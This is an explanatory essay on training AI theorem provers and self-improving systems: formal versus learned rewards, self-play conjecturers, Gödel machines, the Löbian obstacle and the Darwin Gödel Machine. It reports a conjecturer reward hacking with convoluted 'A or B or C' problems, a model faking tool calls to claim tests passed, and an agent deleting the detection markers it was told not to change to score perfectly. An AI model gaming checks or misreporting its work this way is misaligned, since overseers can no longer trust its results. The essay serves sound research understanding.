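| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The result on *Hard2Verify* (2025) is the most relevant to hard problems, because that benchmark uses strong models' answers to recent olympiad questions. But the advantage may not come from Lean. The Lean-labelled data also resembled the proofs in most of the tests more closely than PRM800K did, since PRM800K contains short solutions with final answers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they didn't try labelling the same proofs with an AI judge. Their labels were also noisy. In the two most common classes of mathematical error, another model judged 26 of 60 steps labelled as wrong to be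 sound.

The second experiment used Lean itself as the training target. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, and it was right 87.8% of the time. They then trained a prover with a mixture of these predictions and real verdicts from Lean. After one pass through the training data, it solved 62.2% of miniF2F with one attempt per problem, compared with 62.4% for a prover trained only on real verdicts. Each training step took about 31% less time. So a prover can be trained despite some mistakes in its reward, at least for a short run. The predictor had learned from 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked, so the method speeds up training but still depends on Lean.

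The third experiment shows that a formal reward can also make a model worse, and that a model has to be reasonably good at Lean before it can learn much from such a reward. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a model that had to write out its reasoning on logic puzzles and then give a complete Lean proof. It earned the reward on only 14% of one set of puzzles and 4% of a harder one. The code that compiled was usually a single automated tactic that had little to do with the written reasoning. The model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for its final answers.

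### What experiment would settle it?

None of these experiments directly compares a formal reward with a learned one for training a prover. A fair test would start with copies of one model that can already write proofs in both prose and Lean. One copy would train on rewards from Lean, another on rewards from a learned grader, and perhaps a third on a mixture. All would get the same problems, in both formats, and the same total computing budget, which would cover running Lean and training and running the grader. The test should also count the hours experts spend scoring proofs for the grader and checking formal statements for Lean.

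After training, every copy would write both formal and written proofs for new problems. Lean would check the formal proofs, and experts would grade the written ones without knowing which model wrote them. If a model trained with Lean did better only on formal proofs, it would mostly have learned to write Lean from the formal reward. If it also did better on written proofs, that would be good evidence that strict checking improves mathematical reasoning more generally.

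The problems should range from easy to nearly impossible for the starting model. The grader calculation implies that the two rewards should do about equally well where the model often succeeds, and that Lean should do better where correct proofs are rare. The runs also need to be long enough for the prover to find its grader's weaknesses, because a short test could miss this main disadvantage of a learned reward.

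## Can a prover keep improving on problems it sets itself?

A prover learns most from problems it can solve some of the time, and as it improves, it runs out of human-written problems at that level. A model called a conjecturer can invent new statements for the prover to attempt. If the conjecturer improves along with the prover, the supply of suitable problems could in principle last forever, and the pair could go well beyond what people can prove.

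### The case for an open-ended loop

Game-playing programs are the main precedent. AlphaZero passed human level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Mathematics seems to offer similar conditions, since the rules are fixed, Lean can check attempts continuously, and there are infinitely many statements to try. A forum post, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, argues that wherever feedback has been automatic and easy to get, superhuman AI has needed relatively little research effort.

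Some sceptics reply that Gödel's theorem, which says that some true statements can't be proved from given axioms, limits how far a prover can improve. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora questions this in *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?* The same limit applies to people who use those axioms, so it's no reason for a prover to stop at human level.

Christian Szegedy's *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave the best-known version of the optimistic case. Szegedy, then at Google, predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and argued that the best route was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He counted as mathematics anything that can be specified precisely, including the behaviour of computer programs, so he expected mathematical skill to carry over to other domains.

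His proposed loop has two halves. A system that reasons better can fill larger gaps in written arguments, which helps it translate them into formal ones. Better translation then supplies more formal statements to learn from. He also listed ways this could fail:

- The first translator might be too weak to start the loop.
- A loose filter might let in bad translations, and training on them would make later ones worse.
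- The system might produce mostly false statements, which it can never prove, and stop improving.
- It might master one area of mathematics and never cross into the next.

Szegedy didn't want the system to explore mathematics on its own from the axioms. He knew of no way to steer such a search towards interesting theorems, and thought the results might look like "alien mathematics". In an interview with the Hungarian news site Qubit, *Tíz éven belül jön a mesterséges matematikus* (2021), he said machines would first have to learn from human mathematics what people find interesting. By 2025 he was putting more weight on formal verification as a source of training data for models that surpass human scientists in particular fields, according to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025).

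Parts of the forecast have held up well. In November 2026, Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages centred on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that a polynomial map never sends two points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near a point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three points to the same place. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result shows the potential of language models to become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had described.

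But we can learn little from these successes about whether a prover can improve on problems it sets itself, because the systems behind them started from models trained on a vast amount of human writing, and people chose the targets.

### No opponent sets the difficulty

Self-play gives a chess program an opponent of its own strength, which a prover lacks. Every chess game also starts from the same position, and the rules determine who won.

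The rules of mathematics determine whether a proof is valid, but not which statement to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) calls this a crucial and often neglected difference from board games. The theory of self-play also doesn't transfer easily to theorem proving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that earlier analyses mostly cover zero-sum games, while a prover and a conjecturer have different roles and cooperate.

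The obvious way to train a conjecturer is to reward it for statements that are hard but provable. This rules out statements that are trivial or false, but difficulty is a poor measure of mathematical value. Suppose a conjecturer joins 20 unrelated facts with "and", and the prover has a 90% chance of proving each. The prover then proves all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the combined statement looks suitably hard. But the prover learns almost nothing from it that it couldn't learn from the separate facts.

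### Minimo starts from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues built a system called Minimo that learns from nothing but the axioms of one area of mathematics. A single language model, which starts with random weights, writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a conjecture piece by piece. At each point, software works out which continuations keep the statement well formed and lets the model choose only among those. After "the successor of", for instance, only an expression for a number can follow. Without this help, an untrained model would write gibberish.
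2. The model searches for a proof with a tree search, in a small proof environment called Peano that offers a finite list of possible steps.
3. If the search succeeds, the software rates the conjecture's difficulty by how improbable the proof was under the current model.
4. The model trains on the proof and on the conjecture, labelled with its difficulty. In the next round, the software asks for conjectures with a "hard" label.

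The standard for "hard" rises as the model improves. A proof that the model was unlikely to produce in round 1 may be routine by round 5, so a statement must then be more difficult to earn the same label. This keeps the problems matched to the model's ability, as an equally strong opponent does in chess.

Most early searches fail, so Minimo also learns from failures through hindsight relabelling. Suppose the model assumes x = y and tries to prove x + z = y. It won't succeed, but it may derive x + z = y + z along the way. The software then treats that result as the original goal, which turns the failed search into a correct proof of a different theorem. Poesia and colleagues extracted hundreds of new theorems this way.

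Minimo got better at proving theorems in all three domains it was tested on: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It also got better at proving theorems it hadn't seen in training, taken from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, an introduction to Lean. The second result matters more, because a model can easily improve on problems it sets itself without improving on any others. Still, these domains are tiny compared with Mathlib, and Minimo's only standard for a good conjecture is how hard it is to prove.

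Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, a program from the 1970s, had the opposite limitation. It used built-in principles to judge which ideas were worth pursuing, and it arrived at prime numbers and unique factorisation, but it didn't try to prove anything.

### STP starts from a language model

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied the idea to full-scale Lean. Its Self-play Theorem Prover starts from a pretrained language model, which acts as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer writes variations on theorems that the prover has already proved. Lean checks the prover's attempts, and the conjecturer trains on those of its statements that the prover barely managed to prove. The prover learns by expert iteration, retraining on its successful proofs.

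After generating 51.3 billion tokens, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of translated problems. The previous best result from expert iteration was 13.1%. Conjecturing may not explain the whole gap, because the earlier result may have used a different model and less computing power. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model solved 65.0% of the test half of miniF2F but only 8 of 644 PutnamBench problems.

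*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems were diverse, and that the constantly changing training data made training unstable.

### What happens in a long run

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), including Ma, ran this kind of training for about 200 rounds to see how far it would improve the prover, DeepSeek's small model with 7 billion parameters. They counted how many of a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems the prover had solved at least once.

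In each round, the prover tries every problem eight times. For each one it hasn't yet solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem, and the prover tries that eight times too. A third model, the Guide, rates how relevant the new problem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The conjecturer's reward is

> reward = (1 − s) × q

where s is the share of the eight attempts that succeeded and q is the Guide's score, from 0 to 1. The first factor drops to 0 if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in that round. A clean problem that the prover solves once in eight tries, with q = 0.9, earns about 0.79. A convoluted one with the same success rate and q = 0.1 earns about 0.09.

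Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Problems solved | What the conjecturer produced |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Most; projected limit 67.1% | Clean problems related to the targets |
| No Guide | Projected limit 65.5% | More solvable problems, but long and convoluted |
| Conjecturer never trained | Fewer than without the Guide | A fixed range of problems that the prover soon mastered |
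| No targets and no Guide | No better than training without a conjecturer | Many hard problems that didn't help with the targets |

Without the Guide, more than 80% of the invented problems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The invented problems' conclusions were also almost ten times as long on average. Extra clauses are probably an easy way to adjust difficulty without adding any mathematics. This is reward hacking, because the conjecturer exploited a reward that didn't measure what its developers wanted. Lean's verdicts were still right, so this differs from a prover exploiting a faulty checker.

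The last row of the table matters most for the idea of an open-ended loop. A conjecturer with no human target and no judge of quality kept producing hard, provable problems, but they were useless for the problems people cared about, so Szegedy's worry about interestingness turned out to be a practical one.

The Guide's benefit is less clear than its effect on style. Its projected advantage is 1.6 percentage points, and the projections shifted by about 1.1% when the researchers dropped half the data. The researchers had also shaped the Guide's standards by reading invented problems during a long trial run and changing its instructions whenever they saw a new flaw.

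In the headline result, the small model eventually solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, but the comparison was uneven. The large model had four attempts per problem, while the small one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds and had also trained on those problems. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer, and the full system's projected limit was about 7 points higher.

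### Do the gains add up to a limit?

A simple model helps to separate steady progress from a plateau or an explosion. Suppose the first round of training raises ability by g, and each later round yields r times the gain of the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

> Sₙ = g + gr + gr² + ... + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

The formula comes from multiplying the sum by r and subtracting the result from the original, which cancels everything except g and grⁿ. If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the total approaches g/(1 − r), however long training continues. If r is 1, the formula doesn't apply and the total is ng.

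With a first gain of 5 points on some scale that has no maximum:

| r | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 250 | None |
| 1.1 | 80 | 5,820 | None |

Improvement can feed on itself even when r is below 1. Suppose each round makes the prover 20% more productive, while the remaining problems need 30% more work. Then r = 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92. The prover's gains help it make the next ones, but the problems get harder faster than the prover gets better, so the total still converges.

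#### What the measurements suggest

OpenAI's 2022 prover gained about two percentage points each time the number of rounds doubled. If one step in the model is a doubling of effort instead of a single round, r is about 1. The gains then show no sign of a limit, but each step takes twice as much effort as the last. At that rate, the prover would need to reach round 64 to score six points higher than it did at round 8, and round 512 to gain another six. Eight rounds are too few to show whether the pattern would last.

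Bailey and colleagues fitted their results to a curve that does level off:

> R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C attempts, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the eventual limit. M is the value of C at the midpoint of the rise, and B is the steepness of the rise. Once C is much larger than M, the remaining gap A − R is roughly (A − R₀)(M/C)^B. Doubling C then multiplies the gap by 2^(−B), so each doubling gains 2^(−B) times as much as the one before. This factor is r in the simple model, and it is below 1 for any positive B.

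The formula has a built-in limit, so a good fit can estimate where the plateau is but can't prove that there is one. The share of problems solved can't exceed 100% in any case, so the informative result is how low the projected limit is, at 67.1% even with the Guide. Some of the other third may be impossible to solve, because the researchers used GPT-5 mini to remove faulty translations and it may have missed some.

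The system also hadn't reached that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the 3,323 problems unsolved after 4 million attempts, and the full system solved just under 10% of those after 8 million attempts. Even if it solved all the others, its total would be at most about 63.5%, so the last few percentage points of the limit are an extrapolation.

#### How to estimate r

To estimate r well, researchers would need to measure several things that these studies measured only in part:

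- The score after each round on new problems, with the same amount of computing per round. Bailey and colleagues mainly tracked the training problems.
- Ability on a scale without a ceiling, such as how much computing the prover needs to solve problems of a given difficulty. On a percentage scale, gains have to shrink near 100% even if the prover is improving as fast as ever.
- The same computing budget spent without retraining, and again with a conjecturer that never trains. The differences would show how much each part of the loop adds.
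- Several separate runs with large test sets. On 500 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a ratio between two gains of 1 point each would be mostly noise.

Precision matters because small changes in r can change the limit a lot. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the limit, and at an r of 1.01 there would be no limit.

### Does training add abilities or only make them more frequent?

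There may be a plateau for another reason, which is that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is

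> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented example, a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training. Training raises the success rate on A to 60% but lowers the rate on B to 0%.

| Attempts (k) | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 8 | 24% | 50% |
| 32 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better than the original with one attempt but much worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover across several model families in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems on the Minerva benchmark before training than after it. The original models could already have produced the trained models' solutions. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

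A model could guess the short answers to the mathematics problems, so the researchers checked some of the reasoning by hand. They looked at the grade-school questions that each model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, at least on easy problems.

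Researchers at NVIDIA replied in May 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can also take a model beyond its original abilities.

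The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in a realistic number of attempts. They accept that even random typing would produce a correct answer given an astronomical number of attempts. Their critics can reply that raising a success rate from one in a million to one in ten is learning. Repeated failure is also ambiguous, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.3%, but the rate needn't be zero.

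Both readings matter in practice with Lean. A prover can use a large k because the checker can pick out one valid proof among thousands of failures, so losing problem B is a real loss. Frequency also matters for training, because a statement the model almost never proves rarely produces a reward to learn from.

The evidence from provers favours the view that training can increase the range of problems a model can solve. OpenAI's 2022 prover solved more problems when computing power went into retraining than when the same amount went into more searches. Bailey and colleagues' system also solved more than repeated sampling from the original model did. These results don't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, because a training loop's total includes every problem solved by any version of the model along the way, while Yue and colleagues tested one version at a time. They also found that the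 range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Minimo is a clearer counterexample to the strongest form of their claim, because it started with random weights and so can't have had much mathematical ability for training to bring out.

### Improving the training method

In Minimo, STP and Bailey and colleagues' system, training changes the model's weights but not the method, which people improved. Bailey and colleagues tried three forms of reinforcement learning and tuned the settings of each. One of them, CISPO, made the prover's attempts so similar that it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the researchers chose a different form. They also stopped rewarding proofs that used a tactic called `try`, because the prover kept getting stuck in infinite loops with it.

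In the simple model, a fixed method has some value of r, and a better method can raise r or start a new burst of gains when the old ones fade. A system that found such changes for itself would have a much stronger claim to recursive self-improvement than one that only updates its weights. The same question would still apply to changes in the method, which is whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Testing each change would also take a lot of computation, since the problem with the conjecturer's style became obvious only after millions of attempts.

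As a small step in this direction, Bailey and colleagues suggest training the Guide too, rewarding it for favouring problems that soon lead to a solution of their target. The Guide's standards would then change during the run, but by a rule that people had chosen.

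## Can an AI prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

A system that redesigns its own training method has to tell good changes from bad ones. It can test each change, but tests take a lot of computing power and can miss harm that appears later. It could instead accept a change only after proving that the change helps. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out in detail how such a machine would work. Nobody has built a practical one, and the best-known attempt replaced the proofs with tests.

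### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver that acts in the world and collects rewards. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs that a rewrite of the machine's software would raise its utility, meaning the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

> u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + ... + r(T)]

Here t is the current time step, T is the last one, r is the reward at each step, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

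The proof searcher reasons from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the rewards, and the cost of every computation and action
- whatever people know about how the environment responds
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of data
- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- the utility function

It may seem circular for software to contain a full description of itself, but a program can print its own code, so this causes no logical problem. The machine then works as follows:

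1. The searcher runs many short programs that build proofs. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording a fact about the machine's current memory, so they can't insert an invalid step.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite of the machine's software.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in the target theorem, u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t). The time t lies slightly in the future, because the check itself takes time.
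4. If it does, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

"Don't switch" means the machine keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof of the target theorem therefore also proves that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. But this comparison with continued searching also makes the theorem much harder to prove, because the proof must account for everything the searcher might find later.

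### Why has nobody built one?

One obstacle is the time it takes to search for a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-building program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 64 possible instructions, each 20-instruction program gets about 1 part in 10³⁶. Even if the right program needed only a microsecond to produce its proof, the search would take around 10³⁰ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Language models have made this obstacle much smaller.

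The axioms about the environment are a bigger problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. For example, adding a testing tool designed for one set-up may confuse a coding agent working in another. The effect depends on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody knows axioms from which to derive that effect.

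Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when a rewrite's value has no proof. He overlooks that people improve software mostly by trying changes and measuring the results.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power, a machine would have trouble proving that it can rely on a successor's proofs. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as Lean's logic. T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, □φ is the statement, written inside T, that T proves φ, and ⊥ is a contradiction. Two theorems limit what T can prove about itself:

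> **Gödel's second theorem:** T ⊬ ¬□⊥
>
> **Löb's theorem:** if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

Gödel's theorem shows that T can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it proves anyway.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom ¬φ. Then T′ proves ¬□φ, because □φ would imply φ. If T doesn't prove φ, then T′ is consistent. T′ also proves this implication, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So T′ is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

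### The trust obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied this to self-modifying AI. Suppose that system A takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It considers building a faster system, B, that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. To build B, A must first prove that everything B does will be safe:

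1. By reading B's code, A can prove (B does b) → □Safe(b), because B acts only on proofs.
2. A needs to prove (B does b) → Safe(b).
3. To get from one to the other, A needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe.

A would therefore have to prove each possible action safe in advance, but B was built to find proofs that A couldn't. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) places it within the wider problem of how an AI system can reason reliably about smarter future versions of itself.

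The obstacle doesn't arise when B hands over a finished proof. A can check the proof line by line, and T then proves that the action is safe without assuming anything about B. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the difficulty comes from approving every future judgement at once.

### Ways round the obstacle

#### Use a stronger theory than the successor's

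If "safe" means that some harm never happens, A can use T plus the axiom that T is consistent. Kang and Kim explain that if T proved a false claim of this kind, there would be a specific counterexample, which a finite calculation in T would verify, so T would contradict itself. A can therefore trust a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can't trust another one like itself. A system that starts with ten layers of such axioms can have only ten generations of successors, each with a weaker theory.

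A technique called model polymorphism is meant to avoid this loss. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) discusses a 2015 paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied it in HOL, another proof assistant. The technique requires a stronger assumption, that an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals exists.

#### Weaken the rules for reasoning about belief

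*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three rules and the existence of sentences that refer to themselves:

- If the system proves φ, it proves □φ.
- From □(φ → ψ) and □φ, it can conclude □ψ.
- From □φ, it can conclude □□φ.

The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow such sentences, and it proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. An agent using either one loses some natural steps in reasoning about its own beliefs. Weakening the logic in this way can't repair Lean's logic, because ordinary provability necessarily obeys all three rules.

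#### Use probabilities instead of proofs

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI introduced in 2016, treats the probabilities of mathematical statements like prices in a market. It adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. In the long run, such a system learns to trust its own future probabilities, but nobody has a useful bound on how long this takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Trusting its future beliefs also doesn't ensure that a system can safely build a successor, a problem discussed in the LessWrong post "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

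*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) conjectures that a program that uses incomplete arguments to estimate how likely a statement is to be true might be able to trust itself. Nobody had built such a program when the paper was published.

#### Keep part of the system fixed

A simpler option is to restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. AI provers that use Lean already work this way, since developers can replace the model without changing the kernel or the axioms. However, the fixed part can't improve, and a system that may act only on checked proofs must forgo any action for which it has no proof.

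It's unclear how much the obstacle matters for systems that don't base their actions on proofs. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI believed that whatever obstructs proofs would also obstruct practical reasoning. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* points out that an agent without formal trust in its own reasoning has no clear reason to believe that even its continued existence is valuable. The problem therefore affects systems that never modify themselves, so it looks more like a limit on acting only on proof than a special danger of self-improvement.

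### What can a system prove about a change today?

Some changes to software are easy to prove correct. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and here are a slow and a fast way to calculate them:

```lean
def slowFib : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | n + 2 => slowFib n + slowFib (n + 1)

def fibPair : Nat → Nat × Nat
  | 0 => (0, 1)
  | n + 1 => let p := fibPair n; (p.2, p.1 + p.2)

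def fastFib (n : Nat) : Nat := (fibPair n).1

theorem fibPair_eq (n : Nat) :
    fibPair n = (slowFib n, slowFib (n + 1)) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => simp [fibPair, ih, slowFib]

theorem fast_eq_slow (n : Nat) : fastFib n = slowFib n := by
  simp [fastFib, fibPair_eq]
```

`slowFib` recalculates the same numbers repeatedly, while `fibPair` keeps the last two and moves forward one step at a time. The final theorem covers every n, which testing could not do. For n = 40, the slow version as written makes 331,160,281 function calls, and the fast one makes 41 calls to `fibPair`.

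The theorem doesn't show which version is faster. Equality works in both directions, so the same proof would justify replacing the fast version with the slow one. Someone could also prove how many calls each version makes, but the running time in seconds depends on the compiler, the processor and the memory, so a developer would measure that. In Lean, a programmer who has proved that two functions are equal can mark the theorem with `csimp`, and the compiler then uses the second function in place of the first, whether or not it is faster.

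*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the idea to a programming language that can change its own rules while it runs. In the original language, `(+ 1 2)` gives 3, but `(2 3 4)` has no meaning because 2 isn't a function. One proposed change makes a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers after it, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The system accepts this change because it comes with a Lean-checked proof that programs that already worked still give the same results. It refuses another change, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. A program can also change the rule for accepting changes, but only if the new rule passes a similar check one level up.

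Amin's proofs show that a change preserves old behaviour, but not that the new behaviour is useful. Such proofs are still valuable for self-modification, because a system could prove that a change preserves certain safeguards and then test whether the change helps.

#### What would "reasons better" mean?

Retraining a model is meant to change its answers, so a proof that the new model behaves like the old one would defeat the purpose. A proof of improvement would need a formal statement of what "better" means, and the obvious candidates all have problems:

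- "The new model's answer to every question is at least as good" is almost certainly false, because retraining can make some answers worse even when most get better.
- "The new model does better on average on the questions people will ask" requires a mathematical description of those questions and a rule for scoring the answers.
- "The new model solves more of these 500 problems" is precise, but the practical way to prove it is to run both models on the problems. The proof would just be a record of a test.

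### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with tests of this last kind. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, an agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it by editing its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code. Better agents are more likely to be chosen as the starting point for later rounds, but any agent in the archive can be, so one bad change doesn't end the search.

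The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real software problems in Python, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also tried the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks from the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
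| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of these gains are far too large to be due to chance. The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is probably because the search favours agents that happen to do well on its own 50 tasks. The last row is weak evidence because, if that test used 200 tasks, the gain is only nine tasks.

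Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents were also better at making the next improvement. The full system is closer to recursive self-improvement than retraining with a fixed method is, but it couldn't change its language model or the rules of the search. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

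#### An agent that cheated

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool, so it could report that all tests had passed without running any.

To detect this, the software added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes by removing the code that logged the markers, although it had been told not to change them. Another agent scored 1.67 through real improvements. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

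A check like Amin's could have rejected the cheat, because removing the markers changed something the program already did. But a rule strict enough to preserve all existing behaviour would also have blocked many useful changes.

### Later systems

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several systems that also test changes instead of proving their value. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may lead to better ones. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their changes, whereas earlier systems of this kind usually kept that procedure fixed.

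A system that tests many changes to itself is likely to accept some useless ones by chance. If it tests 80 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will accept four on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that accepts a change only if it passes a test with a fixed error budget for the whole process. "Anytime-valid" means that the guarantee holds however often the system checks the results. Such a certificate is weaker than a proof but much stronger than a higher score on one benchmark. The system does not change the underlying language model, so the tests can only select among behaviours that the model can already produce.

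### What does a failed search show?

A system that accepts only proved changes has to decide what to do when it finds no proof. Kang and Kim show that, in general, failure to find a proof can't be a reliable sign that none exists, however good the prover is.

Suppose that a model proposes proofs of a statement, a checker tests them, and the search stops after a set number of attempts. It returns "yes" if a proof passes and "no" otherwise. If the checker is sound, "yes" is always right. If "no" were wrong for only finitely many statements, a program could run the search, correct those answers from a table, and so determine for every statement whether it has a proof. No program can do that, so "no" must be wrong for infinitely many statements.

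This argument applies however good the model is, from blind search to a model trained on every proof ever written. It also covers a model that retrains itself during the search, because the whole process is still a program. A better model finds more proofs within the same budget, but its failure to find a proof still doesn't always mean that none exists. The exception is a class of problems where people know in advance how far a search has to go.

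Kang and Kim acknowledge that their argument rests on known results. The argument also gives no error rate, so the failures could be rare among the statements people care about. How much the failures matter depends on the use. A Gödel machine that misses a proof only misses an improvement. But if a model searches for ways to break out of a sandbox and finds none, people may rely on the sandbox even though a way out exists.

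### Proofs of safety need a model of the world

A proof that no escape route exists would avoid this problem. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step the program can take, and rules out the harm. The proof then covers every possible run without examining each one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Szegedy, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes guarantees like this for AI systems in general. It requires three things: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The bound applies to the world as the model describes it. If ε is the bound and δ is the chance that the model leaves out something important, then

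> chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

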